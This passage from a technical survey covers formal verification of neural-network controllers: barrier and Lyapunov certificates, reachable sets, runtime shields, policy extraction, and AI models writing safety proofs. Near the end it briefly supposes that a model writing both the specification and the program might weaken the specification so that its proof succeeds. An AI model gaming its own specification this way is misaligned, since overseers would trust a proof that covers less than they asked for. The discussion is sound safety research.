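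A barrier function B describes such a set with one formula. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, give these conditions for a system that moves in steps:

```
B(x) ≤ 0        for every starting state x
B(x) > 0        for every unsafe state x
B(x') ≤ B(x)    for every state x
```

B starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For a system that moves continuously, with dx/dt = f(x), the last condition becomes

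```
∇B(x)·f(x) < 0    wherever B(x) = 0
```

The left side is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. B is falling everywhere on the boundary, so the state can't cross it.

Staying safe is different from reaching a goal. In the one-number example, the constant policy π(x) = 0.5 keeps the state in range but drives it towards 1. To prove that a system settles at a target state x*, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like energy draining away. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use these conditions on an invariant set S:

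```
V(x*) = 0
V(x) > 0                      for every other x in S
V(x') − V(x) ≤ −κ·V(x)        for every x in S, with κ > 0
```

The policy π(x) = −0.2x gives x' = 0.3x, so V(x) = x² shrinks to 9% of its value at every step. This allows κ to be 0.91, and the state approaches zero. A system's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it settles at its target. A Lyapunov function proves that S lies inside this region.

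Both kinds of function are certificates, which have to be found by search. Checking a certificate means proving a few inequalities over a region, and neural network verifiers already do something close to that.

### Reachable sets

The other main approach needs no certificate. A tool starts from a set of possible states R₀ and computes where they can go:

```
R(t+1) = { f(x, π(x)) : x in R(t) }
```

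If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for as many steps as the tool computed. Tools usually compute somewhat larger sets, because the exact ones are too complicated.

In the one-number example, suppose the state starts within 0.2 of zero and the only known bound on the network is 0.6. The state is then within 0.7 of zero after one step, 0.95 after two and 1.075 after three. This proves safety for the first two steps but not for the third. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that such guarantees typically last seconds rather than minutes or hours, while a car's cruise control should be safe however long the trip is.

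Errors in the bounds also build up with each step. Under the policy π(x) = −0.8x, the next state is x' = −0.3x, so the state shrinks quickly. A tool that bounds 0.5x and π(x) separately misses that they partly cancel, and computes that the range can grow by a factor of 1.3 per step. Starting from a range of 1, its bound after ten steps is about 13.8, while the true value is below 0.00001. Manganaris and colleagues describe how early tools had this problem and how later ones reduced it by approximating the network's function with a polynomial, which preserves the relation between state and action.

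Tools can also work backwards from the unsafe states to find every state that could lead to them. The traditional method does this on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a six-dimensional system needs a trillion points.

### Controllers trained together with their certificates

Yang and colleagues train the controller and the Lyapunov function V together. During training, a fast search looks for states where V fails to decrease and adds them to the training data. When the search stops finding any, α,β-CROWN, the network verifier that won the 2026 competition, checks the conditions over the whole region. The method resembles vericoding because the same process produces both the controller and the evidence for it, and can change either to make the proof work.

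| System | Dimensions | Controller's hidden layers | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 layers of 8 units | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 4 layers of 8 units | 39 seconds |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 2 layers of 8 units | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum, only its angle measured | 4 | 3 layers of 8 units | 94 seconds |
| Drone with a six-ray distance sensor | 8 | 2 layers of 8 units | 8.9 hours |

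In the last two rows, the controller doesn't have access to the full state. Another small network estimates it, and the estimation error counts as part of the state, which doubles the number of dimensions. Verification time depends much more on this number than on the size of the controller, because the verifier has to split a region whose volume grows with every dimension.

Earlier work required V to fall everywhere in a fixed box. With that requirement, the training method would have failed on the drones, because the search always found counterexamples. Yang and colleagues require V to fall only where it is below a threshold, which is the region the guarantee covers anyway.

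These proofs are about systems that move in steps. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) cover continuous motion in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. They use a theorem by Vladimir Zubov, which describes the exact edge of the region of attraction, to choose training points on both sides of that edge. On the systems where they could compare, they found regions 5 to 150,000 times as large as those found by earlier methods.

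Verifying continuous motion is harder, because the rate of change of V is a sum of products, and linear bounds on products are loose. α,β-CROWN took about 4 seconds for each two-dimensional system, but 21 hours for a four-dimensional system, a cart that balances a pole. For a six-dimensional drone, it took 58 hours to prove only that the drone stays within a certain set, not that it settles at the target. For a drone that moves in three-dimensional space and whose state has 12 dimensions, Li and colleagues simulated more than a million flights. All of them reached the target, but these tests don't prove that every flight would.

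Both papers also identify mistakes in earlier guarantees. One research group meant to leave out only the region around the target where every coordinate is below 0.1 in absolute value, but its code left out every state where at least one coordinate is. In a box with six coordinates that each run from −1 to 1, the intended region is a millionth of the volume, but the code left out 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. After the group corrected the code, training no longer succeeded on that system.

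The other mistake violated a Lyapunov proof's assumption that a system at its target stays there. Li and colleagues tested published controllers and found one that applied a force of 0.37 at a target where the correct force was zero. The system could not rest there, so the guarantee was void. In both cases the verifier worked correctly, and the errors were in the surrounding mathematics.

### Reusing a proof about the physics

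Teuber and colleagues start from an existing proof, so they don't have to search for a certificate. They use differential dynamic logic, a language for proofs about programs that control continuous motion, and its proof assistant, KeYmaera X.

The existing proof is about a control envelope, a rule that states which actions are allowed in each state. It shows that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe forever. A network verifier then only has to prove that the network obeys it:

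```
for every state x in the invariant set,  π(x) is an allowed action in x
```

The braking policy shows what such a check can find. Let v be the closing speed, d the gap, and T the time between decisions. With the same brakes as before, the car needs v²/16 metres to stop closing the gap. Braking is always allowed. Not braking is allowed only if the car can still stop after waiting until the next decision:

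```
d − v·T > v²/16
```

The same weights can be safe or unsafe depending on how often the computer runs them. With one decision per second, the policy breaks this rule at v = 30 and d = 86, because it doesn't brake until the gap is about 85 metres. One second later the gap is 56 metres and the car needs 56.25. With ten decisions per second, the policy obeys the rule at every closing speed up to about 43 metres per second.

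The rule contains v², but ordinary neural network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that approximates nonlinear conditions with linear pieces, sends the pieces to a network verifier, and uses an SMT solver to discard counterexamples that exist only because of the approximation.

They applied it to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Each network handles one previous piece of advice and has six layers of 45 units. The researchers checked eight of them against a published envelope, assuming that the other aircraft flies level. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six could each lead to a near collision. In one case, after the pilot had been told to climb, the network reversed the advice, and the aircraft came dangerously close six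 seconds later.

For each unsafe network, the tool took 4 to 5.5 hours to list all the regions of dangerous states, which numbered between about 5,000 and 49,000. A developer could use these regions for retraining or hand them to a backup controller.

### Controllers that use cameras

A closed-loop proof needs a formula for every part of the loop, and nobody has a formula that maps a car's position to the pixels its camera will record. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a trained image generator, as in the taxiing benchmark, and the proof covers the generator, the controller and the dynamics together.

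Akinwande and colleagues divide the starting states into small cells. For each cell they first simulate many runs to look for a crash. If they find none, they bound the images the generator can produce, then the actions the controller can take on those images, and then the states that follow. If the bounds are too loose, they split the cell, and they also work backwards from the unsafe states.

Their generator can produce many images for the same state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator that produces exactly one image per state. This removes variation that never occurs in reality and would loosen the bounds, but it also means the proof doesn't cover real variation, such as the same road at dusk. According to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), other work on cameras has mainly dealt with runway landing and lane tracking.

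In a survey, Manganaris and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about learned robot policies in general. Methods that compute reachable sets need highly accurate models and have mostly worked in small simulations, such as those of drones and simplified cars. Many tools handle only networks of shallow or moderate depth, while the best current robot policies use transformers and generative models like those used for images. The researchers expect progress to come partly from accepting weaker guarantees, such as probabilistic ones that cover short periods.

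### What a proof-writing AI can add

Language models can propose certificates, much as they propose invariants for programs.

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a small transformer to guess Lyapunov functions. There is no general method for finding them, so the researchers made training examples backwards. They picked a function V and built a system for which V falls. With V = x² + y², for example, they could combine motion straight towards the origin with motion around it:

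```
dx/dt = −x − y
dy/dt =  x − y
```

The system spirals inwards, and V changes at the rate −2x² − 2y². The model receives only the two equations and has to recover V. On new random polynomial systems, it found a Lyapunov function for 10.1%, compared with 2.1% for earlier techniques. It also solved 12.7% of non-polynomial systems, for which no algorithm existed. Some of the unsolved systems may be unstable and so have no Lyapunov function.

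General language models soon did well on easier collections of systems. Taheri and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 100 systems, 68 of which also needed a controller. It solved 41 from a single prompt and 90 when it could look up similar solved systems and see which conditions had failed.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete system so far. A language model proposes a certificate and, where needed, a controller. SMT solvers check the conditions they can handle, and a proof-writing agent tries to prove the rest in Lean. The system verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems, compared with 63 for a single proposal without feedback.

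One of their examples has two dimensions and a cosine in its dynamics. The state starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc around the point (2, 2). The model generated a controller and the barrier B = x₁² + x₂² − 1 (with the sign changed to match the conditions above), so the safe set is a disc of radius 1. SMT solvers proved every condition except that B decreases over time at the edge of the safe set. One solver ran out of time because of the cosine, and the others couldn't handle the problem at all.

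The Lean agent succeeded on its third attempt. On the edge, where x₁² + x₂² = 1, the rate at which B falls is the sum of three terms. The controller contributes at least 1, a term with x₁·x₂ subtracts at most 0.7, and the only term with a cosine is (1 + cos x₁) times a square, which is never negative. B therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.3. A person would find this argument in a few minutes, but a solver that searches for numbers can miss it.

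As in vericoding, more detailed feedback helped the agent repair proofs. Of 26 failed proofs, it repaired one when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when shown Lean's raw messages, and 21 when the system sorted the messages and suggested lemmas.

Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that their conditions imply safety or stability, which is the step that was wrong in the two earlier guarantees. If a Lean theorem requires the target to be a resting point, someone has to prove that it is one before applying the theorem.

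The controllers in this system are short formulas, not trained networks, so the result is vericoding for control and doesn't show that AI can verify a learned policy. Extending it to a learned policy would require a bound on the network, which language models are poorly suited to computing. A network verifier could supply the bound as a certificate, a checker in Lean such as the one by George and colleagues could confirm it, and AI could write the rest of the proof. Control envelopes look like an especially good target for AI because one proof about an envelope covers every network that stays within it.

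### When the model of the world is wrong

Every proof in this section assumes that the formula for the dynamics is right. Suppose the state in the one-number example really moves by x' = 0.6x + π(x). With the bound of 0.5 on the network, the state can reach 1.1. The network verifier's result and the proof are both still correct, but the system is unsafe.

Including a disturbance in the proof can account for some of this error. The difference between 0.6x and 0.5x is at most 0.1 within the safe range, so the proof with a disturbance of 0.1 and a bound of 0.4 also covers the real system, provided there is no wind as well. The more error the proof allows for, the less freedom the controller has. With a disturbance of 0.5, the simple bound falls to zero and the controller must output zero. A condition that depends on the state can allow for larger disturbances, since the policy π(x) = −0.5x cancels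 the drift and keeps the state in range for disturbances of up to 1. No controller can keep the state in range if disturbances can be larger than that.

Teuber and colleagues proved the two networks safe only under the assumption that the other aircraft flies level. When they let it climb or descend, they found counterexamples for both networks. They also trained a controller to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but their proof attempt showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its range, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

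A small error in a physical constant can also mean that a proof no longer applies. Li and colleagues model a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has a mass of 0.486 kilograms. At the target, its controller produces exactly the thrust needed to hold up that mass. If the drone also carries a small camera, that thrust is too weak and the drone sinks, so the target is no longer a resting point. The published controllers failed the same condition. The heavier drone might still hover safely a little lower, but the proof doesn't cover it.

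A proof-writing AI could help by proving the theorem for a range of masses instead of one, and Cao and colleagues' benchmark already includes systems with unknown constants. The AI can also write the dynamics in a formal language, but when asked to describe a particular drone, it may return the textbook equations for drones in general, a risk that Claude's formal version of Etcd illustrated. Lean would accept those equations, and only measurements of the real drone could reveal the difference. These measurements can support a claim like "the disturbance stays below 0.1" for the conditions they were taken in, but they can't prove it for untested conditions such as a storm.

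## Guarantees that need no proof about the network

A closed-loop proof about a network takes longer with each added dimension of the system, and developers have to redo part of it whenever the network changes. They can avoid this by keeping the network and adding a shield that overrides its dangerous actions, or by replacing the network with an ordinary program and proving that the program is safe. Either way, the proof is about written code, which vericoding tools are good at.

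### A shield for a braking car

Suppose a learned policy drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. Full braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 20²/(2·5) = 40 metres to stop. The policy picks an acceleration ten times per second, and the shield either applies it or brakes.

If the policy picks an acceleration of 2 m/s², the shield works out what would happen over the next tenth of a second:

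```
distance covered          20·0.1 + ½·2·0.1²  =   2.01 m
new speed                 20 + 2·0.1         =  20.2 m/s
distance needed to stop   20.2²/10           =  40.80 m
gap needed now            2.01 + 40.80       =  42.81 m
```

The shield therefore allows the acceleration only if the gap is at least about 42.8 metres. At 41 metres the car could still stop, but not if it accelerated first.

For any gap d and speed v, call the state permitted if d ≥ v²/10, so that the car can still stop in time. The whole shield is then

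```
d' = d − 0.1·v − 0.005·a
v' = v + 0.1·a
if d' ≥ (v')²/10:   carry out a
else:               brake
```

where a is the policy's acceleration, and d' and v' are the gap and speed a tenth of a second later. A full version also handles a car that comes to rest within that tenth of a second.

The theorem behind a shield is that from every permitted state, every permitted action leaves a safe fallback. Here the fallback is full braking. If the shield carries out the policy's action, the next state is permitted because the shield has just checked that. If it brakes, a is −5, and

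```
d'        = d     − 0.1·v + 0.025
(v')²/10  = v²/10 − 0.1·v + 0.025
```

The gap and the stopping distance change by the same amount, so if d ≥ v²/10 held before, it still holds. By induction, a car that starts in a permitted state never hits the obstacle.

The proof uses no facts about how the policy picks a, so it covers every policy, whether that is a network with a billion weights or a random number generator. Teuber and colleagues had to prove that each of eight aircraft networks obeyed a rule of this kind, and six didn't. A shield applies the rule while the system runs, so it also works with a network that would otherwise break the rule.

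### Computing a shield from a specification

The braking shield came from a formula for stopping distance. For systems with a finite number of states, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute a shield automatically from a temporal logic specification and a rough model of the environment.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When its valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out whether the valve is open or not. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The policy has to learn to save energy because nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

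The algorithm treats this as a game. One player sets the valve, and the other chooses the flows and wins if the specification is ever violated. The algorithm removes every state from which the second player can force a win. The shield then blocks any action that could lead out of the remaining states. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The shield won't open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres if the valve closed.

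A shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can correct the policy's choice afterwards. Correcting works even for a policy that has already been trained without a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, meaning that a shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. A shield built from a vaguer model therefore blocks more actions.

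Developers can also use the shield during training. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), this lets the policy learn which actions the shield will reject, and the early feedback can speed up learning considerably. The shield usually has to stay on after training, because a policy that has learned to avoid most unsafe actions may still pick one.

These shields enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. The office robot's instruction to visit the break room eventually is not a safety property. No single action violates it, because the robot can always go later.

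### Deriving a shield from a proof

For continuous motion, the shield can come from a proof about the physics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses ModelPlex, a method in the proof assistant KeYmaera X. ModelPlex turns a proved model into simple arithmetic checks and proves that the checks are correct.

One check determines whether the model permits an action. Another compares the system's last movement with the model's equations. As long as the movements fit the equations, the policy can choose only permitted actions. Otherwise, the proof no longer applies, and the policy can take any action. Fulton and Platzer proved that if the model is accurate, a system with these checks stays safe during and after training.

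They tested this on a simple cruise control, in which one car follows another. After 100,000 training steps, they tried the policy from each of 12,848 starting states:

| | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the checks | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without the checks | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The checks prevented every crash, but the car lost the one ahead in 96% of cases. This is probably due more to the very basic learning method than to the checks, since the policy trained without them followed properly even less often. When the researchers randomly shifted the car's position in 5% of steps, which the model does not account for, 5 starting states led to a crash with the checks and 10,561 without them.

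In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) tested a neural network on a simulated highway. They proved a braking rule for a car following another in a single lane. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as possible while the car behind reacts late and has weak brakes. The proof covers trips of any length.

The network chose between braking, coasting and accelerating. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. It had never learned to handle this because cars in the training simulator rarely brake hard. With a shield there were no crashes, and the simulator's performance score rose from 5.4 to 16.5. A shield doesn't always reduce performance, since crashes also lower the score.

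Prebet and colleagues compared two ways of overriding the network when its first choice is unsafe. One brakes, and the other takes the safe action the network ranks highest, which was sometimes to coast. Both prevented every crash and got the same score.

They also trained another network with many more emergency stops. It didn't crash in 1,000 test runs, but a network verifier then found thousands of situations in which it crashed, so a shield would have been useful even for this network.

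### Shields proved by AI models

People wrote the proofs behind these shields. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to write such proofs in KeYmaera X. The loop resembles the ones for ordinary programs, but the model also analyses the problem first and summarises what went wrong after each failed attempt.

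They chose five problems that KeYmaera X's own automation could not solve, including a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction and the cooling system of a nuclear plant. GPT-5 proved all five, each within eight runs and a budget of $24. A human expert had needed three days for the cooling system. The model solved only two problems when it received the full history of its attempts instead of the summaries.

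One problem concerns a forest with x prey animals and y predators, whose numbers change according to

```
dx/dt = a·x − b·x·y
dy/dt = d·x·y − g·y
```

A forest department can add animals only at unpredictable times, and it must keep both the prey and predator populations above a minimum forever. The solution is to bring the prey to x = g/d and the predators to y = a/b, where both rates of change are zero, so the populations stay the same however long the department has to wait. With a = 1, b = 0.1, d = 0.01 and g = 0.5, that means 50 prey and 10 predators. GPT-5 turned this idea into a 49-line proof script that covers every permitted value of the four constants. A tool that simulates the equations could check only particular values over a limited time.

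Kabra and colleagues then had the model find the control rule itself from the problem and an informal description of the desired solution. The system checks that a controller following the rule always stays safe and never runs out of permitted actions. A shield needs exactly these two properties, so a rule that passes the check can serve as a shield for any policy. The approach worked for four of the five problems.

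The result is the clearest evidence that AI can do the proof work for shields, but five hand-picked problems are a small sample. Kabra and colleagues describe their study as the first of its kind. The results probably understate what AI can do now, because GPT-5 is well behind the best current models.

The same idea applies to software agents. *Tether* (2026) uses a language model to look for Lean proofs that a set of run-time rules keeps secret data away from an agent, however many steps the agent takes.

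### What a shield depends on

A shield needs correct measurements. Suppose the car's distance sensor reads 3 metres too high. At a reading of 42.9 metres, the shield allows the car to accelerate, but the real gap is 39.9 metres, and the car would crash even if it braked at once. If engineers know that the error is never more than 3 metres, they can add 3 metres to the required gap. A reliable bound on the error is hard to get if the distance comes from a neural network that interprets camera images.

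*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) discusses policies that map sensor data directly to actions. Such a policy doesn't have to calculate distances, but its shield does, so the developer may have to add another sensor, such as radar, just for the shield.

The model also has to be right. A shield built for dry roads brakes too late on wet ones. A shield built for wet roads, where braking is half as strong, is safe in both conditions, but it keeps the car twice as far from obstacles on dry days as the dry-road shield would.

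The highway study shows how easily a model can differ from the system it describes. In the simulator's original setup, the "brake" command lowered the car's target speed by 5 m/s instead of applying the brakes directly. A car moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s got a new target of 15 m/s and sped up. A shield that used this command as its fallback could have caused the crash it was supposed to prevent. Prebet and colleagues changed the setup to match the written specification, but acknowledge that in other cases the error might be in the model.

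The simulator also moved the cars in coarse time steps, and some cars crashed even though they braked as the proof requires. These crashes disappeared with smaller steps.

A proof can sometimes change along with its model. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes updating the equations, the control program and the proof together, so that the new version is still safe. A proof-writing AI could make such updates much easier, but it would still need measurements to choose the equations.

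There must also be a safe fallback. If an obstacle appears 30 metres in front of a car moving at 20 metres per second, the state is already outside the permitted set and no shield can prevent a collision. The highway theorem excludes starting positions like this. It also covers only one other car, either ahead or behind. In real traffic, braking for the car ahead can cause a collision with the one behind. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to be another manoeuvre, such as circling, and somebody has to prove that safe too.

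### Replacing a network with a decision tree

A shield leaves the network in control most of the time. The alternative is to replace the network with a simpler program extracted from it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, which extracts a decision tree whose tests usually compare one input with one number.

The braking policy with three weights can illustrate this. It brakes when d is below about 2.8v + 0.3. For speeds up to 30 metres per second, a small tree could approximate it like this:

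```
if v ≤ 10:        brake if d < 29
else if v ≤ 20:   brake if d < 57
else:             brake if d < 86
```

The tree replaces a sloping line with three steps, so it is often more cautious than the policy. At 11 metres per second, the policy starts braking at 31.5 metres and the tree at 57. A tree with more steps would match the policy more closely but would be larger.

VIPER trains a tree to imitate the network:

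1. It runs the current tree and records the states the system reaches. In the first round, it runs the network instead.
2. It records which action the network would take in each of these states.
3. It trains a new tree on all the records so far, with more weight on states where a wrong action would be costly.
4. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree.

The first step runs the tree because a tree that makes small mistakes will reach states the network never reaches, and it has to learn what to do there. The weight of a state is the difference between the score the network would go on to get and the score after the worst possible action. A mistake hardly matters in a state where every action leads to about the same result. With these weights, a tree for the video game Pong needed 769 nodes to play perfectly, compared with 7,967 for a tree from an earlier method that treats all mistakes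 alike.

| Task | Tree | Performance | What the researchers proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong against a wall | 31 nodes | Perfect, like the network | It never misses the ball, after a repair |
| Cart that balances a pole while moving right | 3 nodes | Perfect, like the network | The pole stays up for the first ten steps, in a linear approximation |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Perfect, like the network | Small changes to five sampled states don't change the action |
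| Simulated running robot | 9,757 nodes | 4,014, against 4,189 for the network | Nothing |

Trees are easier to verify than networks because they have fewer cases. A tree with 769 nodes has at most 385 paths, few enough to check one by one. For Atari Pong, each robustness check on the tree took under 3 seconds. When the verifier Reluplex was used on a network, four checks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and a fifth did not finish within an hour.

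The strongest result is for the simplified Pong game. The proof shows that a ball in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so it covers games of any length. For the original Atari game, Bastani and colleagues could prove only robustness because they had no model of how the game works. Both Pong trees took a few numbers as input, such as the ball's position and speed, rather than pixels.

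In the first attempt at the simplified game, the tree played perfectly in its test games, but the solver Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Either making the paddle slightly longer or adding one more rule to the tree fixed this. The original network did not make this mistake, so extracting the tree had introduced it.

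A proof about an extracted program therefore doesn't apply to the network, and the network's good record doesn't apply to the program, unless somebody proves that the two agree. Sometimes agreement in one direction is enough. The small braking tree brakes whenever the policy does, because its thresholds of 29, 57 and 86 are at least as large as the policy's at 10, 20 and 30 metres per second. The tree also brakes in some cases where the policy doesn't, such as that of the car at 11 metres per second. But if the program will replace the network, no proof of agreement is necessary, because only the program has to be safe.

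Later work has improved on VIPER without removing its main limits. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible for their performance. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recent methods that start from game images rely on another neural network to pick out the objects first. A proof about the tree does not cover that network's mistakes.

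The programs that PIRL finds can be short and readable, but Bastani and colleagues report that neural networks outperformed them even at balancing a pole. Some newer methods of this type need people to design suitable building blocks first.

### Recovering the algorithm inside a network

VIPER copies what a network does without examining how it does it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the algorithm a network uses in *Opening the AI black box*. Tegmark, who proposes replacing networks with proved code, co-wrote the paper.

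Their system, MIPS, uses recurrent networks, which process a list one element at a time and pass a few numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS trains the smallest network that performs a task perfectly in tests and simplifies its weights. It then looks for clusters among the hidden states and tries to match each one to a combination of bits or whole numbers. If that works, MIPS writes the network's behaviour as a lookup table and searches for the shortest formula that reproduces it.

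One of the tasks is adding two binary numbers, the same task as in the earlier Dafny example. The hidden states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits, the output bit and the carry. The program that MIPS produced amounts to

```
output = carry XOR s[i] XOR t[i]
carry  = (carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1)
```

where XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the same method as in the Dafny example, but nobody had told the network about carrying. MIPS found it in the weights.

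MIPS recovered a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which guessed each program from examples, solved 30, though often not the same ones. MIPS failed on addition in base 3 and on the running maximum of a list, even though the networks had learned both. In some cases the hidden states were too noisy to match to whole numbers. In others the network represented information with continuous values, so there were no separate states to find.

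The networks were tiny, and none of the tasks was a control policy. Even under these conditions, MIPS recovered only about half of the algorithms, so the experiment gives little support to Tegmark's conjecture that people will be able to extract a larger share of the knowledge in more intelligent networks.

Michaud and colleagues also translated the addition program into Dafny by hand and proved it correct. The Dafny code fixes the length at 10 bits, so the proof covers 2^20 (about a million) pairs of numbers, few enough for a computer to test them all. The invariant from the earlier example would extend the proof to numbers of any length.

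The Dafny proof doesn't cover the network, which might still be wrong on some input outside its tests. A network verifier might rule this out. Given a small region around each of the four clusters, it would have to prove that each of the four possible pairs of input bits takes every point in a region to the correct next region. That would take 16 queries, plus four more to check the outputs. If all 20 succeeded and the network started in the correct region, then by induction the network and the program would agree on lists of any length. The method fails if small errors in the hidden state grow from step to step.

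### Policies that an AI model writes as code

A language model can also write a policy directly, with no trained network to imitate. This is ordinary vericoding in which the specification includes a model of the environment. Examples are the controllers by Cao and colleagues and the planning programs in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*.

It is hard to say how much performance such policies lose on larger tasks, because these projects mainly test whether a policy meets a formal requirement, not how it compares with a trained network. A short formula can be enough for tasks such as balancing a pole, but nobody has written a program that handles all of city driving without learned parts.

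A person should supply the safety requirement. Ma and colleagues point out that if a model writes both the specification and the program, a successful proof shows only that the program meets the model's own specification. For example, a model that has trouble proving that a car never hits anything might weaken the specification to cover only parked cars.

### What vericoding tools could do now

Shields are the best match for current tools. The braking shield is a short sequential function with a clear specification, and its proof takes a few lines of algebra. It is easier than many benchmark tasks that AI models already solve. Shields for systems with harder physics need a tool like KeYmaera X, in which GPT-5 has proved several difficult cases.

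The proof above doesn't account for rounding, because it uses exact real numbers and a car's computer does not. A developer could store distances in whole millimetres and always round towards the more cautious answer, which would turn the problem into one about integers. Researchers have also built a verified way to translate KeYmaera X models into machine code that takes rounding into account, but the highway experiment used ordinary Python code without that guarantee.

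AI could also verify the algorithm that computes shields for finite systems. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step process in which Claude Code writes Dafny versions of published algorithms, along with their specifications and proofs. If somebody did this for the algorithm behind the water-tank shield, one proof would cover every shield the algorithm produces.

Current tools could also prove properties of extracted programs. A decision tree is already a program, and Z3 verified small ones in 2018 without a language model. The proof for the pole-balancing tree covered only ten steps, and an invariant would have extended it. Language models are good at proposing invariants. They could also handle many of the programs from MIPS. One of these computes a running sum by starting at 884, subtracting each number, and returning 884 minus the result. It looks odd, but the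 invariant is simply that the stored value equals 884 minus the sum so far.

Proving that a program agrees with the network it came from is a different job, and it still needs a network verifier.

For programs like binary addition, extraction has little practical value, because anyone who can write the specification can ask a vericoding tool for a program that meets it, without training a network. Extraction is more useful when people can specify what is safe but not what is good. A driving policy may have learned a great deal about smooth and efficient driving that nobody knows how to write down, while "never hit the car ahead" is easy to write down. So far, extraction has worked best on small tasks with a few numerical inputs, which have the least of this knowledge to preserve. A shield can protect a car without extracting any of the policy's knowledge.

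## Whether proofs can reach large models

A shield needs a formula for what is dangerous, and researchers have so far turned only tiny networks into programs. Neither method helps much with a language model that answers questions in ordinary English, or with a large robot policy that works from camera images. The remaining option is to prove properties of the large network itself, and the difficulty depends on the property.

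A worst-case statement covers every permitted input. An example is "for every prompt of 1,000 tokens, the model never prints this password", where a token is a word or a piece of one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of such prompts is

```
50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4699
```

and a single bad one makes the statement false. Suppose the model prints the password on only one prompt in 10^100. Nobody would ever come across such a prompt by chance, but there would still be about 10^4599 of them, and an attacker can search for one.

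A short filter on the output would be enough to stop a model from revealing a password, and a vericoding tool could prove the filter correct. Similarly, "the arm never moves faster than one metre per second" only requires a limit in the code between a robot's network and its motors. But "never help anyone build a weapon" has no formal definition, and "never hurt anyone" requires a model of the people around the robot.

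An average-case statement is a lower bound on performance over a stated distribution of inputs:

```
average of f(correct answer, M(x)) over D  ≥  b
```

Here M is the network, D is a probability distribution over inputs and their correct answers, and f scores each answer. If f gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is a lower bound on accuracy. A few failures no longer make the statement false, but the proof requires a formal definition of D, and nobody has one for the prompts people will type in the future. A fixed set of test prompts can serve as D, but then the proof consists of running the model on all of them, and it covers no other prompt.

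Average-case proofs also have to improve on random testing. Testing a million random inputs from D estimates accuracy to within 0.3 percentage points, with about a 3 in 100 million chance of a larger error. A proof would be more useful for failures too rare to show up in any test, but existing proofs are far from precise enough for that.

### Picking the largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves average-case bounds for small transformers that pick the largest of k numbers. Mechanistic interpretability means working out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. In the main experiment, k is 4 and each number is between 0 and 63. The experiment used 151 networks, each with one layer and about 8,300 weights, trained from different random starting weights. On average, they gave the right answer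 for 99.92% of inputs.

The brute-force proof runs a network on every possible input of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, which makes 64^4 = 16,777,216 inputs. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and the researchers could not feasibly use more than four numbers.

A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. Transformers use attention, which gives each input position a weight and mixes information from the positions according to those weights. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, wherever the two are in the list. The network then copies what it attends to, so each number raises the score of the same number in the output.

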